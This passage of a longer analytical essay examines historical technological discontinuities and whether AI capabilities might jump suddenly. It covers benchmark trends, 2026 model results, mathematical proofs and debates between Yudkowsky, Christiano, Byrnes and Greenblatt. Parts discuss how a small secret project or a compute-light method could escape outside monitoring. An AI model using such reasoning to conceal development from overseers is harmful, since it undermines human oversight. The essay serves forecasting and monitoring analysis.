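| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | Nuclear energy replaced chemical energy |
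| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

Only the sudden advances in nuclear weapons and superconductors clearly began with a discovery in basic science. Several others happened because someone paid to build an extreme machine that was already feasible. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it was inaccurate and its barrel soon wore out. These cases are weak evidence about AI breakthroughs, which would have to come from a new method.

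Some famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin was far less unpleasant to take than the earlier treatment for syphilis, but Grace found no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths or cases. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. Growth accelerated, but the data are too noisy to show whether there was also a jump.

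Jumps often coincided with changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that pattern holds generally, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. She made this comparison quickly and recommends checking it before relying on it. There are also clear exceptions, including pyramid heights. After the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, nobody built a taller structure for nearly 4,000 years.

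### How common sudden advances are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large and clear jump. The share for technology in general is probably much lower, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how they collected around ninety suggestions through social media, personal contacts and a cash reward, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They kept the cases for which they could find data. They call the result "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities and treat the 32 per cent as a loose upper bound. The trends also overlap, since four of the ten events are records for crossing the Atlantic.

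The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, which wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 per cent of the 50. Borrowing the 32 per cent figure, he guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four technologies, or 8 per cent of the 50.

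He also estimated that, leaving out printing, the big jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. This suggests a chance of about 1 per cent a year for a technology that will have a jump at some point. Since he expects only about one technology in ten to have one, the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1 per cent a year.

These figures are rough. Sempere relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article and his own judgement, and he suspects that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps. The share he borrowed comes from cases that AI Impacts chose because they looked sudden. As a partial check, an AI Impacts researcher noted that the group had already studied seven of the technologies in which Sempere saw a big jump. It had found a large, clear jump in three of the seven, a little more than a third, but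 this is a very small sample.

The entries also range in breadth from a whole field, such as robotics, to a single product, such as the condom. A broad field such as AI has more subfields where a jump could happen, but most of those jumps would matter little outside their own subfield.

### Electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied a narrower field with far more data. They used 1.74 million product entries from the catalogues of two electronics distributors and followed 29 properties, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they took the level that only the best 1 per cent of products reached, and counted an advance whenever the record for this level rose by more than about 26 per cent. They found 63 episodes of advance, of which 49 lasted a single observed year. When data also existed for the next two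 years, the first year accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the three-year gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

This does not show that the underlying technology jumped ahead of its trend. Suppose engineers improve a component by 10 per cent every year, but manufacturers launch a new top model only every third year. The catalogue would show a rise of 33 per cent every third year and nothing in between, so every episode would last one year even though the engineers' progress was smooth. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their method tends to produce steps, that gaps in the data can make several years' gains appear as one year's, and that they have yet to compare the results with a model of smooth progress. They chose the 29 properties by hand. A 26 per cent gain is also small by AI standards. If AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve by 26 per cent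 in about two and a half months.

Their forecasting test is more relevant to monitoring. They tested whether the state of the market helps to predict the next advance, using 204 properties. A model with 20 indicators of the market's products and manufacturers made worse forecasts than one that used only each property's past record. When the larger model put the chance of an advance at between 20 and 30 per cent, one followed only 11 per cent of the time. Outsiders who watch what AI companies sell may likewise get little warning of the next advance. But the researchers had no data on prices, sales or work in progress, which might have improved the forecasts.

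### Whether a worse version comes first

Paul Christiano expects a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI to come first. He reasons that the worse version is usually valuable too, and easier to build, so one of the many people looking for something useful to sell will probably build it first.

The historical data give this argument some support. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for product features, such as ship size, but only 0.7 per trend for the rest. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and can find many small ones.

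Even nuclear weapons fit this pattern if the measure is cost. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with development included. The evidence is poor, since the bomb's price comes from an anecdote and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it suggests that atomic bombs were at first no cheaper than TNT for the same explosive energy. They did, however, allow a single aircraft to carry enough explosive energy to destroy a city.

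Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons were an abrupt advance, but argues in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that the case for a discontinuity is much stronger there than for any other technology. There are only a few kinds of energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear. A chain reaction also makes it hard to build a worse bomb first, because making the bomb weaker or less reliable doesn't make it much cheaper. His general argument for gradual progress depends on inferior versions that are useful and easier to build, and nuclear weapons had none.

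A threshold can also cause a jump when inferior versions already exist. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but none could set a transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. When an aircraft did cross in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record jumped in one day even though aircraft had improved steadily for 16 years.

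Missiles had to cause a jump in the same way. An unpowered missile can cross an ocean only if it starts fast enough, and Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the record of Atlantic crossings had flown at 288 knots. These examples support Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano that precursors always exist but their effects are not proportionate. They also show that outsiders can sometimes predict a jump. Anyone following the speed of rockets in the early 1950s could have predicted roughly when they would cross an ocean, though the record of Atlantic crossings alone would have given no warning.

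Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy for AI concerns a single pile of uranium, not the power of bombs. The pile does almost nothing until it has enough material for each splitting atom to split more than one other on average. This threshold corresponds to the point in the mathematical models where the returns to research exceed 1. The analogy explains what such a threshold would look like, but it is not evidence that AI research has one within reach.

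### The Manhattan Project and the small group

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of a secret technical breakthrough. It was a large project that employed well over 100,000 people at its peak and cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 prices. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* puts the spending, which was spread over a few years, at roughly 1 per cent of American output in 1943. About 90 per cent of the money went on factories and producing uranium and plutonium.

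The idea behind the atomic bomb came from a few people. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in late 1938 and published the result, and from 1939 most physicists thought a bomb was plausible. But building one took a government with enormous industrial plants. The inventors of a new AI method would face a similar obstacle only if using the method took a very large number of chips.

The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the public for about three years, mainly because most of the workers did not know what they were making. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on war spending, asked about one of the plants, and the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. A project with many workers is therefore easier to keep secret than it seems if few people understand its purpose.

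The Soviet government found out much earlier. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a weapon. Spies inside the project, such as Klaus Fuchs, later passed on details of the design. Even so, the Soviet Union didn't test its first bomb until 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. L was negative, because Moscow knew of the bomb before it existed, but R was long. Better monitoring would hardly have helped, because the main obstacle was a lack of fissile material.

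People still dispute whether those four years were long enough for the US to dominate. Christiano guessed that a four-year lead was a decisive advantage and that a two-year lead would not have been. Readers of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* objected that the US could not have used its lead to dominate, because it had few bombs and only slow aircraft to drop them. One added that software is different, since a developer can copy a finished program almost at once. An AI developer might therefore need a much shorter lead, provided it had the chips to run the copies.

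The discovery of high-temperature superconductors is a closer example of a small group starting a sudden advance. Two researchers at an IBM laboratory near Zurich discovered the first of these materials in 1986, without a large site or a special budget. Within a year, another team had found a second material, YBCO. The IBM group's lead lasted only months because it published its results, which let others build on them. An AI company that made a similar discovery would have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

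### From a base rate to AI

Sempere raised his base rate for AI, partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a jump for language models. He estimated a 30 per cent chance that AI will have a large and clear discontinuity and, if it does, a chance of about 2 per cent a year that it happens. That gives a 5 to 6 per cent chance over ten years, compared with about 1 per cent for a randomly chosen technology. He says he did not derive the adjustment in a principled way and notes that such figures might apply only while people do the research.

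That is a rough prior for AI, and it is hard to use because jumps are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. In a slow field, a modest gain can equal centuries of progress. Before 1945, one doubling in the power of explosives equalled 600 years. If AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a method that made them a hundred times more efficient overnight would equal only about four years. A ten-year jump would take a gain of 59,000 times, and a hundred-year jump a gain of about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is surely impossible. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the two AI trends it studied, chess and image recognition, but a hundredfold gain in efficiency would not have counted as one, even though it could make a small hidden site dangerous.

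## Breaks in the measured trend of AI capabilities

Scores for large language models go back only a few years, but that is long enough to check whether the pace of progress has changed. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) figures below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the yearly rates are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Date | ECI score | Points gained per year since the row above |
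|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The index rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before December 2024, the midpoint of this period, and by 24.7 in the 21 months after, so progress became about 50 per cent faster. The last two rows are only weak evidence that it is still speeding up. If GPT-5 had scored two points higher, the last two rates would have been 15 and 14.

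### Comparing curves on later data

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers tried eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, they fitted each curve to the early results, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test.

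On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved at a steady rate, two to three times as fast as the others. But some curves that keep getting steeper gave predictions almost as good, so the results don't rule out self-reinforcing growth.

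It cannot isolate the cause either, because in the same few months developers also greatly increased reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) and used more computing power for each answer.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its results best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for those conditions. Its data also start only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

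### Whether reasoning was one wave

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off towards a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, tested curves that do. They used METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025 and treated each horizon as the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model has without reasoning, "reasoning" is what the newer training adds, and the two γs (gammas) are constants. Each part follows an S-curve, which rises faster and faster until its midpoint and then slows. Several such curves in succession can look like steady exponential growth. For example, if each technology multiplies performance by ten over two years and then stops improving, performance grows tenfold every two years until there is no new technology to take over, and then it levels off.

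Ge and colleagues put the midpoint for base ability in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. On this view, continued exponential growth would require further breakthroughs as important as reasoning.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve, which had less than a tenth of the average squared error of METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons, so mistaking three minutes for six counts as much as mistaking three hours for six. Ge and colleagues compared errors in actual time, which gives the few longest horizons the most weight. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair and that they judged the curves on the same data they had used to fit them. They aimed to show that a plateau was plausible, without predicting one.

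Later results contradict the single S-curve, which reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint in June 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5, released two months later, a time horizon of 214 minutes, which implies a ceiling of at most about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

The two-part model is harder to test because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The ECI showed no slowdown by September, but the two forecasts had begun to diverge only two months earlier.

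### How steady gains can look sudden

The size of a jump also depends on how testers score an ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. In one example, arithmetic with numbers of a few digits, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then scores rose steeply.

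Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring rules create most of the sudden jumps in language models' measured abilities. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they found in a large collection of tests appeared under two rules that give no credit for near misses. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. They also produced apparently sudden abilities in image models by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

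The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all be done correctly, and each generation of models gets 10 percentage points better at each step.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one step | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Success on all ten steps | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5.6% | 20% | 60% |

The second generation adds one percentage point to the score for the whole task, and the fifth adds 40. On a test with 100 such tasks, the first generation would usually score zero, which looks the same as having no ability.

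Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these tests are also scored all-or-nothing, so a model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right answer from 10 to 20 per cent if a wrong answer is still more probable.

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the scores, the jump may still matter in practice. Someone who needs all ten steps done correctly has little use for the third generation but a lot for the fifth. Their finding suggests that outsiders could see such jumps coming by measuring the individual steps, but only if they knew in advance which steps a dangerous task requires.

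### Saturated tests, new tests and release dates

As models near the maximum score on a test, they have few points left to gain, so their progress appears to slow. Suppose each generation makes half as many errors per step as the last. The next table shows each generation's score on single steps and the longest task it completes half the time.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
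| Success on one step | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.75% |
| Gain in percentage points | – | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Steps in a task completed half the time | 7 | 14 | 27 | 55 |

The gains on the test halve each time while the length of the task roughly doubles, so shrinking gains near the top of a test don't prove that progress is slowing. They also don't prove that it is continuing, because a slightly better model and a much better one get similar scores when nearly every answer is right.

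Testers sometimes also replace a test's questions. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, but on a corrected set of 43 problems rather than the original 50. The rise is far too large for the corrections to explain, though they could easily account for a change of a few points.

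A similar revision in March 2026 lowered METR's horizons for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If horizons double every four months, a 20 per cent reduction equals more than five weeks of progress.

Release dates can distort the measured trend. If a developer holds back one model and then releases two within weeks, steady progress looks like a lull followed by a surge. A curve fitted to releases also gives more weight to periods with many releases. To check for this, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with daily values interpolated between releases, and its main conclusions held.

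Total revenue can grow faster each year even if each company grows at a constant rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, treats revenue as a benchmark because companies pay for AI only if it is useful. He found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. For example, if one company starts at 9 and triples each year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, the total goes from 10 to 37, 181 and 1,243. The total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, though each company's growth rate stays the same.

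### Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, many people took Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a sign of sudden acceleration. It came two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and was much better at hacking. According to Todd, it was about six months of progress ahead of Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI capability index. But outside estimates put it at about 161 on the ECI, which was roughly on trend, since a rise of 14 or 15 points a year from GPT-5's 150 would have reached about 160 by April.

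Todd supposed that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long tasks than Epoch AI's. But a reader of his article pointed out that the outside estimate converts Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale so people can compare Mythos with other companies' models. Both results therefore rest on the same data. Mythos was a large step for Anthropic, which had been behind on the ECI, and a much smaller one for the field.

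METR's test result for Mythos fits both a continuation of the trend and a large jump. METR reported only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubling every four months, the ordinary trend would have reached 17 hours in two months. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's index that Mythos would have a time horizon of about 40 hours.

Hacking tests give more support for an acceleration. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported progress ahead of the earlier trend. Progress could have sped up in hacking without a similar change in other kinds of work.

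Todd thought the most likely explanations for Mythos's jump were chance and an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times larger. A company can't keep increasing the size of its models that fast, so such a jump brings later progress forward without permanently raising the rate of progress. He could not rule out that models were learning general skills for long tasks, or that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but he doubted that AI was helping enough yet to explain the jump.

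He suggested checking whether the next one or two major models were also above trend on the ECI. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months later and scored roughly six points more than the estimate for Mythos, a rate of about 14 points a year. On that index, Mythos did not start a lasting acceleration.

All these tests may overstate how well models do real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with clear right answers favour tidy tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The agents therefore still failed more than half the time on tasks much shorter than METR's 16 hours, though the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. Naam adds that, from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents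 complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent, according to the April revision of the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent in September.

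Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day using a different harness (the software that passes information between the game and the model). The 62.7 per cent came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The other harness lets a developer's own features manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, treats the lower figure as the comparable one. By that measure, the score about doubled in the six weeks after Opus 5's 30 per cent, whereas using the 99.9 per cent figure would make the gain look threefold.

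The rise from almost nothing to 63 per cent in under six months looks steadier when the scores are expressed as odds, the points a model scores divided by the points it misses. The odds rose from 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.68 in September, roughly tripling each month in both periods. Three scores from two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a percentage score can rise steeply while the odds grow at a steady rate.

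Scores on new tests also tend to start near zero partly by design. Test makers want tasks that current models can't do, and few people would use a test on which models already scored 60 per cent. Developers then work on the weakness that the test exposes.

### Mathematics and cryptography in late 2026

Within a few months, AI went from helping with mathematics research to apparently solving some of the field's most famous problems. Outsiders have checked some of these results much more thoroughly than others.

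| Date in 2026 | Claim | Outside checks by early December |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI: a Millennium Prize problem on the equations for moving fluids | Appears correct, according to mathematicians, but not fully vetted in late November |
| October | OpenAI: 722 manuscripts on many problems | Many come with computer-checkable proofs; OpenAI says the others may contain errors |
| 20 November | Anthropic: the Riemann hypothesis | Two organisations certified the proof |
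| 20 November | Anthropic: a generalised Riemann hypothesis | Outside the scope of the certificate |
| November | Anthropic: VP is not equal to VNP, a problem about the difficulty of algebraic calculations | None announced with the result |
| 30 November | Anthropic: a new theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption | Three researchers reviewed it and found it impractical |

The 722 manuscripts come from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* describes the state of the fluid proof.

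The most thoroughly checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that would explain much about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with an internal version of Claude and released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof the next day, after running several independent checkers on its 17 million lines.

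A valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass such a check. Two other tools therefore confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved matched the standard formulation of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. thezvi reported that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

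These results probably overstate how suddenly the underlying ability appeared. An open problem is an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, because an almost complete proof doesn't count as a solution. Anthropic had announced in August that Claude had improved an older result related to the hypothesis, so some progress was visible beforehand.

Companies may also have spent much more on each problem. OpenAI's September effort involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems, according to a Guardian report cited by Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Alpöge said he worked with Claude for about six weeks and chose the approach himself. To tell how much of the progress came from better models and how much from bigger budgets, outsiders would need to know how many problems each model attempted and solved, and at what cost.

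The encryption result shows how a theoretical surprise can have little practical effect. Lattice-based encryption protects data with mathematical problems that experts expect even quantum computers to find hard to solve. The new attack works in theory, but reviewers said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Anthropic said its method is much slower than existing ones at the key sizes people use. Still, its statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) said the company has less long-term confidence in one family of lattice methods and more in another.

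Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that the agency called these discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a significant threat. The NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices also said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Without a description of the discoveries, outsiders can't tell whether they came from a jump in AI capabilities or from steady improvement.

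### The prediction error of OpenAI's base models

A measure without pass marks would avoid some of these problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the log-perplexity of the company's base models (models before their later training). Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of company code that it kept out of their training data. The second column of the table converts log-perplexity into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

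| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

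Small improvements per token add up over a long text. A drop from 0.80 to 0.76 makes a correct passage of 100 tokens about 55 times as probable. So a modest change in this measure may accompany a large change in what a model can do, much as in the ten-step task.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but it says the important results began once it switched to the model at about 0.76. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Thezvi cautions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity and the mathematical results may have improved together without the lower perplexity causing the results, since most things about the models improve over time. If the association holds, outsiders could use the measure to tell that new abilities are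 likely, but not which ones.

Thezvi points out that log-perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3. But GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later training and reasoning, which log-perplexity doesn't capture. The acceleration therefore appears in 2024 on the ECI and in 2026 on log-perplexity.

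The change in 2026 may also be less abrupt than it looks. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same log-perplexity as GPT-5.5, so OpenAI could build a base model that good more than a year earlier, but at a higher cost. Part of the later improvement may be that models of this quality became cheap enough to use widely.

A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens could also have hidden some earlier progress. If a new method splits the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's log-perplexity rises from 0.91 to 1.01. OpenAI made such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the figures may not correct for it. An uncorrected change would make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.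 Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same data with the same way of splitting text, so Microsoft has also reached roughly this level.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. The acceleration is evidence against the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, in which gains in base ability were already slowing after November 2024. Their broader argument could still be right if the improvement came from a new method whose gains will also run out.

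Log-perplexity also has a lower limit, because some of any text is unpredictable, but nobody knows what that limit is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible value were 0.60, but only about a quarter if it were 0.30. OpenAI expects smaller improvements in log-perplexity to mean larger gains in ability as models approach the limit, so a flattening curve would not be enough to show that progress had slowed.

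## Whether AI's gains came from a few ideas

If most of AI's past progress came from a few ideas, a small group might find the next one and pull ahead, but if it came from thousands of refinements, only a large organisation could gather enough of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky argued that a small team with a few insights could build a machine that left everyone else behind. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small contributions that organisations share, so no team gets far ahead.

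Early measurements supported Hanson's view. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. In many of these areas, better methods had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements, and progress was fairly smooth from year to year. But these were all narrow programs, so their record doesn't rule out an idea that works across many fields at once.

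### A simpler method still to be found

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a version of Yudkowsky's scenario. Byrnes expects that language models will never run ambitious projects alone, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. People can do this, and they all have roughly the same brain design. The instructions for that design fit in our small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple and far more efficient learning method exists, but nobody has found it yet.

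He guesses that training such a system to human level would take about one consumer gaming graphics card. He thinks that once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further work. That work might take two years or less than a week, even without recursive self-improvement. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could then do the same. If he is right, the project would fit in a bedroom, so the searches for chips, cooling equipment and power use described earlier would all miss it.

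The brain shows that a compact design is possible, but not that people will find one soon or that a graphics card could run it. Byrnes bases his hardware estimate on his own views about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend the estimate in that post.

In a reply to Byrnes, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects a weaker version of any new method to come first. That version would be inefficient, so it would need a large cluster, and developers would combine it with language models to get useful results sooner. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. He also points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet developing them took many years.

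Byrnes agrees that weaker versions would come first, but thinks they would do nothing that language models can't already do, so few people would notice them. Another commenter objected that evolution proceeds in small steps, each of which must have been useful, so parts of the brain's method should be useful too. Someone replied that the inventors of the steam engine had working engines at every stage, but a person copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

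The main question for monitoring is where the first dangerous system would run. Greenblatt thinks it would need a large cluster, which outsiders have some chance of finding. Byrnes compares his method to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from scratch and needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled to superhuman in Go takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. But if Byrnes is right about how much compute the starting point needs, a superhuman system would still need only a few hundred graphics cards.

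The two also disagree about whether someone would already have found such a method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare. As a counterexample, he used the Riemann hypothesis, which carried a million-dollar prize and which nobody had proved. The November 2026 proof weakens his example, because it is very long and nobody has yet found a simple idea behind it. A language model also helped produce the proof, whereas Byrnes had expected such models to remain ordinary research aids, like programming libraries.

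His own guess is that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years. A reader on the forum LessWrong saw no reason to expect a much better method within the next 5 or 10 years, since neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's core algorithm. The reply was that people have only recently had enough cheap computing power to try. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers how different a new method would have to be. It lists about six landmarks on the way to current models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024, with the last three in 2017, 2022 and 2024. A successor that kept the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, could arrive much sooner than one that started again from the brain.

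### How fast methods improve

Hernandez and Brown also measured algorithmic progress in image recognition. They found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 44 times less compute.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language-model results and concluded that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That averages about 2.5-fold a year over eleven years, a little below their headline rate of about threefold.

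Later estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Ho, collects several from 2025. They include estimates from a new study by Ho and colleagues, from one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and from one by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky founded. The last column below shows how long, at each rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take to fall a hundredfold, for example from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

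| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Time for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5–64 | 4.2 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2–40 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2–50 | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler statistical method | 20 times | 7–40 | 1.5 years |
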